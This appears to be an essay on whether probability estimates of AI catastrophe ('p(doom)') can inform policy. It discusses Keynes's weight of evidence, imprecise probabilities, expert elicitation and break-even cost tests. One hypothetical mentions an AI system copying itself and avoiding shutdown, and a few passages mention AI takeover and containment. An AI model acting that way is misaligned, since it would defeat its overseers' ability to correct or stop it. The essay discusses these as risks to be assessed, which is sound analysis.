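Mizrahi's *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* argues more generally against deference, on the grounds that experts are prone to much the same cognitive biases as novices, and that their judgements under uncertainty aren't significantly more likely to be true than novices' judgements, or even than chance. If that holds for AI risk, it is a reason to give experts' bare numbers little weight. But it gives lay people no reason to trust their own numbers more, since they have the same biases and know less. It is a better argument for asking experts for their reasons.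 Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* points out that somebody who wants governments to act on a probability owes an explanation for it, unlike somebody offering odds on a horse race, which you can take or leave.

### Defending "about one in ten"

A lay person could defend the number like this:

"I think there's about a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction, or a collapse we never recover from, by 2100. I can't judge how hard it is to control something much cleverer than us, so I'm relying on other people's estimates. In 2023 a group of people worried about AI and a group of sceptics argued about the risk for two months and ended at 20% and 0.12% respectively. I've read the best case I could find on each side and can't tell which is right, so I give each about half the weight. If you gave the sceptics three times as much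 weight as the worried group, you'd get about 5%. I'd go higher if testers found an AI system that could copy itself and avoid being shut down, and lower if years of progress went by without one."

The speaker names an outcome and a date, combines two views of the world instead of counting how many people hold each one, and shows where somebody who disagrees could change the calculation. The equal weights are still a judgement. A critic could fairly say that the organisers recruited the two groups for their opposing views, so the exercise doesn't show that each deserves half the weight. The speaker also can't use this reasoning to support Hubinger's figure, which is for a much shorter period.

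Arguing that so many experts can't all be wrong is not a sound defence of a 10% estimate, even if the head of alignment science at Anthropic, Geoffrey Hinton and the typical AI researcher all give 10%, and ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini give about the same.

This speaker gives the same number but drops Hubinger's "more than" and his ten-year deadline, and counts Hinton's reply to Hubinger's claim as a separate opinion. The typical researcher was answering a question with no deadline, and the chatbots probably got their answer partly from published surveys. If asked what would change their mind, this speaker could only name one of these people announcing a different number.

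## One number, a range or no number in public decisions

When a government acts on an estimate such as "about one in ten", other people bear the consequences, so it needs to know how far it can rely on the number, unlike someone who only has to convince listeners in a conversation. Some theorists want experts to report how much evidence supports the number, or to give a range instead. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to keep such numbers out of policy altogether.

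### How much evidence supports a number

In *A Treatise on Probability*, the economist John Maynard Keynes (1921) compares two urns of black and white balls. The first is known to hold equal numbers of each colour, while the mixture in the second is unknown. The probability of drawing a white ball is 50% for both, but there are much better grounds for saying so about the first. Keynes called this difference the weight of an argument. Probability depends on the balance of evidence for and against a claim, while weight depends on the total amount of relevant evidence. New evidence therefore always adds weight, whether it raises or lowers the probability.

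Two equal probability estimates can respond differently to new evidence. Suppose you know that half the balls in one urn are white, but you don't know the mixture in a second urn and consider every mixture equally likely. The chance of drawing a white ball is 50% for both. If you draw a white ball from each urn and put it back, the chance that the next ball is white stays at 50% for the first urn but rises to about 67% for the second. An estimate of 10% for AI catastrophe is like the estimate for the second urn, because a few years of research on controlling AI systems could easily move it to 2% or 40%.

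Keynes also noticed that the argument for a claim has the same weight as the argument for its opposite, since evidence for one is evidence against the other. People often forget this when they argue about p(doom). A critic who says that hardly any evidence supports a 10% chance of catastrophe is also saying that hardly any supports a 90% chance of survival.

Keynes doubted that his idea of weight had much practical use. He thought it plausible that we should consider weight when deciding what to do, but struggled to find a clear example. If we know little and could learn more, it is often best to do so before acting. But he saw no principle for deciding when to stop looking, and called this "a very confusing problem".

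### Using a range

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) suggests thinking of an imprecise probability as the opinion of a committee inside one person's head. Each member has a precise probability for everything, but the members disagree. When evidence arrives, each updates separately by Bayes' rule. A reader who can't choose between the sceptics and the worried group in the 2023 collaboration might have a committee whose estimates run from 0.12% to 20%. A discovery twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't would move the range to between 0.24% and 33%.

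You could never learn anything if you started with a range from 0% to 100%, though that range might seem the most modest. If the committee includes members as close as you like to both ends, some will still be that close after any amount of evidence, so the range will never shrink.

Ranges can explain choices that single probabilities can't. Suppose an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. For the same prize, many people would rather bet on drawing red than blue, and would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first choice implies that red is more likely than blue and the second implies the opposite, so no single set of probabilities fits both. A range can fit both, if someone's probability for blue runs from zero to two thirds and they prefer bets with known odds. A minister may similarly prefer spending on flood defences,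 whose benefits engineers can calculate, to spending on AI safety. Some experiments suggest that this pattern of bets is rarer than researchers used to think, and some people may choose this way because they suspect that whoever offers the bet has rigged it.

### How a range can lose money

In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010), the philosopher Adam Elga argues that a perfectly rational person would never have a range of probabilities in place of a single one. He admits ranges are tempting. Suppose a stranger in the street pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It seems silly to say the next object has a 54% chance of being toothpaste, and much more natural to say the chance is somewhere between 10% and 80%.

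Elga then offers two bets, one straight after the other, and tells you about both in advance:

| | If the next object is toothpaste | If it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | You lose $10 | You win $15 |
| Bet B | You win $15 | You lose $10 |
| Both bets | You win $5 | You win $5 |

Someone with a single probability will always take at least one of the bets, because A is worth taking at any probability below 60% and B at any above 40%. But if your range is 10% to 80%, your committee is split about each bet, so it seems reasonable to turn each one down. You then miss the $5 that taking both would have guaranteed.

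Governments could make the same mistake. Suppose one is offered a stake in a data centre that will earn $15 billion if AI proves safe and lose $10 billion if it doesn't. It can also fund a safety programme that will lose $10 billion if AI proves safe and earn $15 billion if it doesn't. Together the two earn $5 billion either way, and the government gives that up if it declines both because nobody knows the odds.

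Elga considers and rejects several rules that would prevent this. You could bet as if your probability were the midpoint of the range, 45%, but using exactly 45% to bet is as hard to justify as believing it. You could let each choice narrow your range, but then putting on a rain poncho would have to make you more confident that it will rain. Or you could follow a rule that anyone who has turned down A must take B. Elga objects that B offers the same money whether or not you were offered A first, so someone who cares only about money has no reason to treat the two cases differently.

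In reply, Chandler's *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* defends ranges with a worst-case rule, under which you choose the option whose lowest expected pay-off is highest. Suppose your range is 10% to 80%. If you have taken A, taking B as well guarantees you $5 in total, while keeping A alone could have an expected loss of $5 (if the probability is 80%), so you would take B. If you have turned A down, B alone could have an expected loss of $7.50 (if the probability is 10%), so you would turn B down too and get nothing. Since you can foresee this, you take A and then B.

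Chandler proves that the worst-case rule keeps people with any range from refusing both bets, as long as they know that both are coming, remember their first choice and expect to choose rationally the second time. Several looser rules still allow people to refuse both. *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (Bradley and Steele, 2014) also concludes that Elga assumes too much and that people with ranges can make reasonable sequences of choices.

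The worst-case rule has drawbacks, though. Critics point out that people who follow it will sometimes avoid free information, which is awkward if the main reason for admitting ignorance is to reduce it. In AI policy, the rule could also let the committee member with the highest estimate determine the decision. If a government has to choose between paying for a safety measure and doing nothing, and its range is 0.12% to 20%, it will act as if the risk were 20%, because that is the worst case for doing nothing. The lower end of the range will make no difference.

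Elga's argument is about perfectly rational people, and he allows that two of them might assign different exact probabilities given the same evidence. It doesn't show that an adviser should conceal a disagreement by reporting one figure. A minister can reasonably ask for the range, but will also need a rule for making a decision based on it.

### Belief and plausibility

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Andrew Lohn (2026) proposes asking experts for more than a probability. He uses the example of a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank, and asks how strongly you should expect to roll a star.

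At least one of the die's six sides has a star, so the evidence supports a probability of at least 1/6, or 17%, for a star. Lohn calls this the belief. Two sides have no star, so at most four could have one, and the probability is at most 4/6, or 67%, which he calls the plausibility. If you guess that the unseen sides are like the ones you have seen, the probability is 1/3. Belief and plausibility differ because you haven't seen three of the sides, and if you looked at them, all three numbers would become the same.

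Lohn suggests describing an expert's view of AI catastrophe with three numbers that add up to one. They are the expert's certainty that it will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is C, plausibility is C plus I, and probability is C divided by C plus N. Two experts can then both say 25% and mean very different things:

| | C | N | I | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
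|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The die | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 17% | 67% | 33% |
| Expert with no ignorance | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Expert with almost nothing but ignorance | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |

The expert with no ignorance is describing something like a roulette wheel, so a policymaker who trusts this expert has no reason to wait for more research. The other expert has almost no evidence either way, and a fall in N from 0.003 to 0.001 would double that expert's probability to 50%. A policymaker who trusts the second expert should probably pay for research first. Lohn in effect quantifies Keynes's idea of weight.

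These numbers could also show where a disagreement lies. In the 2023 collaboration, the concerned group initially put the risk at 25% and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. Lohn shows that both groups could have had the same belief in catastrophe, 0.05%, if the sceptics were half ignorant and the concerned group almost entirely ignorant. They would then have disagreed only about how good the evidence for survival was. As Lohn accepts, this is probably not what happened, because the concerned group also had arguments for catastrophe that the sceptics found weak.

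The biggest problem is that the result depends on how an analyst interprets the part of each expert's certainty that isn't assigned to catastrophe. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe, and nobody has asked what the rest means. If it is all ignorance, the combined belief in catastrophe is 32%, because there is no evidence of catastrophe only if both experts' evidence fails (0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68). If the rest is certainty that there will be no catastrophe, one standard method of combining the two gives a belief of 4.2% and another gives 3%. Lohn calls it an important shortcoming that different methods can give strange and varied results.

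His formula for probability also involves a choice, because it ignores the unseen sides of the die and so in effect assumes that they resemble the seen ones. Someone who gave each unseen side an even chance of having a star would put the probability at 5/12, or 42%. By the same reasoning, the expert who knows almost nothing would give a probability of about 50% instead of 25%.

The inputs would come from the same experts who now supply p(doom). Lohn suggests that policymakers keep asking them for a probability, and also ask separately how strong the evidence is for the outcome and against it. Analysts could then discount the answers of experts they don't fully trust. If an expert gives 20% for catastrophe and 80% against it, and analysts think that expert is only 30% reliable, they would record 6% for, 24% against and 70% ignorance. But somebody has to choose the 30%, and Lohn admits that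 belief and plausibility are also attempts to "quantify the unknowable". They may be less accurate than probabilities because analysts have less practice with them. Belief and plausibility could be more accurate if it is easier to judge whether an expert is reliable than whether the expert is right.

The two extra questions are worth asking even if nobody does the arithmetic. They take almost no effort, and an expert who says "25%, but I have very little evidence either way" tells a minister much more than one who says only "25%".

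### What vague words lose

In 1961 President Kennedy asked the US Joint Chiefs of Staff to assess a plan to invade Cuba with exiles. They privately put its chance of success at about 30%, but told him in writing that it had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote the report thought readers would take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable. He approved the Bay of Pigs invasion, which failed.

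Friedman, Baker and colleagues tell this story in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* to introduce a test of whether exact numbers are better than vague ones. They used 888,328 forecasts from a tournament that an American intelligence research agency began sponsoring in 2011. The questions were about world events, such as whether North Korea would explode a nuclear bomb by a certain date. They rounded the forecasts to match the categories that analysts use in reports, such as seven phrases or three levels of confidence, and compared the rounded forecasts with what happened.

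Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate. The result didn't depend on extreme forecasts, short deadlines or a particular scoring rule, and it held for many kinds of forecasters, including people without special training in numbers. Rounding would have done little harm if the difference between a 60% and a 70% chance were only a matter of gut feeling, as many foreign policy analysts had argued.

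We have no reason to think that the digits in a p(doom) also contain information, or that someone who says 8% knows something that someone who says 10% doesn't. The tournament's forecasters could draw on news about the countries involved, and researchers could check the answers to their questions. Nobody can run the same test on extinction. The little evidence we have about such estimates suggests that their digits don't contain information, since the college graduates' median fell 600,000-fold when the answer format changed and they saw a few examples.

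But replacing the number with a phrase would be worse. A 2017 American intelligence report listed phrases that divide the scale from 0% to 100% into seven equal parts. The lowest part runs up to about 14%, so one in a million and Hubinger's 10% would get the same phrase, unless he meant more than 14%. A coarse scale for extinction risk should separate 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10%, because differences of that size can change a decision.

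### Separate scales for likelihood and confidence

Friedman and colleagues also warn against confusing probability with confidence. Most people would say with high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. But the 2017 intelligence report on Russian interference in the 2016 US presidential election said that the CIA and the FBI had "high confidence" that President Putin wanted to help Donald Trump win, while the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence". A reader can't tell whether the National Security Agency thought the claim was less likely or thought the evidence was thinner.

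The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change tries to avoid this confusion by using two scales. It rates its confidence in a finding from very low to very high, based on the quality of the evidence and how well it agrees. It uses separate terms for likelihood, in which "very likely" means at least 90% and "exceptionally unlikely" means at most 1%. If the panel gives a likelihood without mentioning confidence, readers can assume that confidence is high. Under that convention, an estimate of 10% for extinction by AI would have to come with a label such as "very low confidence". This is less ambitious than Lohn's method, because the confidence rating doesn't enter any calculation, but it avoids his problem with combining experts.

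Granger Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has spent decades asking experts for probabilities and thinks this is useful only under certain conditions. The most basic is that the experts know enough to make a prediction, which isn't true in every field. He also thinks interviewers should have experts review the evidence on both sides before giving a number, since people tend to be overconfident. If the experts have very different pictures of how something works, he advises against simply averaging their estimates and would rather check whether the decision depends on who is right.

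By these standards, the AI Impacts surveys are weak, since they collect quick answers to emailed questionnaires. The 2023 collaboration was much better, because its participants spent weeks on the evidence and had to summarise the other side's view. It still doesn't meet the basic condition, because nobody knows enough about superintelligent systems to predict whether people could contain one.

### Whether a state may act on such a number

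Narayanan and Kapoor think the main problem is legitimacy. In a liberal democracy, they argue, the state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a policy rests on a probability, the government has to be able to explain that probability, and only the forecaster can provide the explanation. This matters most when a policy imposes large burdens that fall more heavily on some people than others. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models openly, which would hurt the companies and researchers who rely on those models. They could fairly ask why they should accept that harm because of a number that nobody can derive from past cases or a tested theory.

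Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to researchers making these forecasts, and they think companies and other private decision-makers may find them useful. They even prefer the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction, which they strongly disagree with, because it was blunt and contained no numbers. In their view, experts turn vague fears into precise-looking figures, and policymakers then turn the figures back into vague fears. In the preface to the 2026 reissue, they say they don't expect advocates to stop using probabilities, but want policymakers to understand that no validated method produced them.

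A common reply is that a government's decisions imply a probability even if it refuses to state one. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. A government that accepted only such policies would act as if the risk were negligible, whatever it believed. Narayanan and Kapoor also compare such estimates themselves. When Lina Khan gave 15% and called herself an optimist, they wrote that her number was about a thousand times too high for that label, which suggests that they would call about 0.015% optimistic.

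But the reply doesn't settle the question of legitimacy. A jury that thinks a defendant is 80% likely to be guilty should still acquit, because the state needs very strong evidence before it takes away someone's freedom. Acquitting doesn't mean the jury believes the defendant is innocent. Narayanan and Kapoor could make the same argument about restrictions on AI. They think the burden of proof falls on people who want restrictions, which is why they discuss only reasons that estimates might be too high.

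In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price accepts that the burden of proof can fall more heavily on one side, but thinks that with AI it falls on those who want to dismiss the danger. He borrows a comparison from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Criminal courts try hardest to avoid convicting innocent people, while emergency rooms try hardest not to send home anyone with a heart attack, so they examine many patients who turn out to be fine. Which mistake an institution should worry about most depends on how much harm each would do. If ignoring a warning about AI could lead to eight billion deaths, Price thinks we should behave more like the emergency room.

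Price's paper predates Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, but another of his points bears on their demand for numbers that a government can explain. Risk managers often have only rough, disputed expert judgements to work with, as NASA did before the Challenger launch. Its managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure per launch, while its engineers estimated about 1 in 100. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 missions, so the engineers' rough estimate was far better than the managers' figure. But the engineers had built and tested the parts, and Price admits that the link between experts and the danger is much less direct for artificial general intelligence, because nobody has built the system they are worried about.

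The two sides also worry about different people. Narayanan and Kapoor worry about those whom a restriction would burden. In The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz points out that the people who bear most of the risk from AI aren't the ones making the decisions, and compares the companies to the bankers of 2008. Véliz is critical of p(doom) and thinks forecasters are "clueless". But if it is illegitimate to burden people because of a guess, it also seems illegitimate to expose them, without asking, to a danger that some of its makers put at 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) compares AI with planes, drugs and nuclear reactors, where almost nobody would accept such a risk. In those industries, governments require companies to show that a product is safe before selling it, rather than having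 to prove that it is dangerous.

One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay questioned its claim that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone can know that restrictions would increase it. The reader was happy for governments to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but thought the policies should also make sense if the risk is high.

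Another reader thought that p(doom) is the wrong number for policy because a government needs to know how much a particular measure would reduce the risk. We can estimate the danger from an asteroid if nobody intervenes, then ask how much a deflection mission would help. AI has no such starting point, since it wouldn't exist without human activity, and companies already try to make their systems controllable because customers want that. A government can still compare the future with a certain law to the future without it, so the reader went too far in concluding that probabilities are useless here. But that comparison requires at least two uncertain numbers, so p(doom) alone is not enough.

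### The break-even test

The $10 billion safety rule that halved the risk was worth its cost at any risk above 0.02%. A government can work out such a threshold for any measure before it looks at the estimates, and so avoid some of these arguments. The expected benefit of a measure is the probability of the catastrophe, p, times the loss it would cause, times the share of the risk that the measure removes. The measure is worth its cost if

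p > cost / (loss × share of the risk removed)

Suppose a measure removes a fifth of the risk. If it costs 1% of what we would lose in the catastrophe, p has to be above 0.01 / 0.2, or 5%, for the measure to be worth taking. If it costs 0.01% of the loss, p only has to be above 0.05%. If we value the loss from extinction at $100 trillion, the low figure used earlier, the first measure costs $1 trillion and the second $10 billion.

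| Median estimate | p | Cheap measure (above 0.05%) | Expensive measure (above 5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, 2023 | 0.12% | Yes | No |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% | Yes | No |
| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | 3% | Yes | No |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | 10% | Yes | Yes |
| Worried group, 2023 | 20% | Yes | Yes |

These groups answered slightly different questions, so the comparison is rough. Still, all five should support the cheap measure, even though the highest estimate is more than 160 times the lowest. For the expensive measure, the difference between 3% and 10% changes the decision, but the differences between 0.12% and 3% and between 10% and 20% do not. This is so even though 3% and 10% are proportionally much closer than the sceptics' and AI experts' estimates.

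A range works in the same way. If the whole range is above the threshold, the government can go ahead without choosing a number. Elga's objection arises only when the threshold falls inside the range. An estimate of 0.12% to 20% is precise enough to decide on the cheap measure but too wide to decide on the expensive one.

Small errors matter near a threshold. The AI forecasters that Harford describes put the chance that AI kills about a billion people by 2050 at less than 5%, down from 6% at the project's launch 12 days earlier. A measure that cost 1% of the loss from that disaster and removed a fifth of the risk would have passed a cost-benefit test at the launch and failed it when Harford wrote. A government should not reverse its decisions every two weeks, so it should treat a result this close to the threshold as undecided.

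The share of the risk that a measure removes matters as much as p, but people argue about it much less. If the cheap measure removed only a hundredth of the risk, the threshold would rise from 0.05% to 1%, and the sceptics' and superforecasters' estimates would fall below it. If it removed a thousandth, the threshold would be 10%. A measure might also increase the risk. Suppose it has a 60% chance of removing a fifth of the risk and a 40% chance of adding a fifth. On average it removes only 4%, which makes the threshold 0.25%. If the two chances were equal, the measure would be worthless at any level of risk. So if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restrictions on AI would increase the danger, a high p(doom) is a reason to oppose the restrictions.

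The test also partly answers Keynes's question about how long to keep gathering evidence. Suppose the government thinks the sceptics' 0.12% and the worried group's 20% are equally likely to be right. The average is about 10%, so the government should go ahead with the $1 trillion measure. But if the sceptics are right, the measure will save only $24 billion on average and waste the other $976 billion. Research that first settled which group was right would have a 50% chance of preventing that waste, so it would be worth up to about $490 billion, less whatever the delay costs. If the government instead knew that the risk was 10%, as we know the mixture in Keynes's first urn, research into the size of the risk would be worth nothing. Two estimates of 10% can therefore justify different decisions if they have different weights.

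The break-even test makes a decision easier to explain, because a minister can say "this is worth doing if the risk is above 0.05%, and even the typical sceptic thinks it is" without claiming to know the risk. It doesn't fully answer Narayanan and Kapoor, because some reasonable people put the risk below 0.05% and the test adds up costs without showing who pays them. A ban on open models could cost the country little and still ruin a few firms. The government could compensate those firms and include that cost in the test.

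### When the loss is enormous

Some people think that extinction would be far worse than a $100 trillion loss, because it would also prevent all future generations from existing. If the loss is a million times larger, the threshold for the $1 trillion measure falls from 5% to 0.000005%, or 1 in 20 million. Even the graduates' second answer, 1 in 30 million, is close to that. If the loss is ten times larger still, their answer is well above the threshold.

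At that point almost any measure passes the test. One that removes a millionth of the risk might pass, and so might two that work against each other, such as halting AI to prevent a takeover and speeding it up to prevent a plague. Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* objects that almost any cost seems tolerable once extinction is on the other side of the calculation, although how bad an outcome would be is little evidence of how likely it is. Narayanan and Kapoor compare the reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that you should believe in God however unlikely God's existence is, because the penalty for being wrong is infinite.

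Price's 2023 paper addresses a similar objection, that if tiny probabilities matter, a big enough imagined disaster would rule out almost anything. He calls this a reasonable point but thinks it isn't relevant to AI, because experts' probabilities are far from tiny. His reply is fair for someone who accepts 10%, or even 0.1%, but less convincing if the evidence for those figures is weak, since the enormous loss then outweighs almost any doubt about the probability. Price also suggests the safety record of commercial aviation, roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten our species. Nobody could show that the risk is below that, because the chance of a mistake in the argument would be far more than one in 10 million. The limit makes sense as a reason to investigate, which is cheap, but as a condition for building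 AI it would amount to a ban.

Scientists on what became the Manhattan Project faced a similar problem in 1942, when they worried that an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated whether the reaction could sustain itself, rather than multiplying a guess by the value of the world. They found that the reaction couldn't sustain itself, and the first test went ahead in 1945. Nobody can do an equivalent calculation for AI yet, because there is no theory of superintelligent systems comparable to the physics of hot gases.

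Governments can still limit how much huge numbers distort their decisions. They can count the large stakes on both sides. If delaying AI might also delay cures or defences against other catastrophes, the harm from a delay grows along with the loss it is meant to prevent. They can also compare safety measures with each other instead of with doing nothing. If one measure removes 2% of the risk from AI for $1 billion and another removes 3% for the same money, the second is better whether the risk is 0.1% or 20% and however bad extinction would be, because the probability and the loss are the same for both.

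A government would still need rough probabilities to divide its money between AI and other dangers. Harford complains that the AI industry is distracting us from nuclear war, pandemics and financial collapse. If a billion dollars would remove 1% of the risk from AI or 2% of the risk from engineered viruses, and the two catastrophes would be equally bad, the money should go to reducing AI risk only if an AI catastrophe is more than twice as likely.
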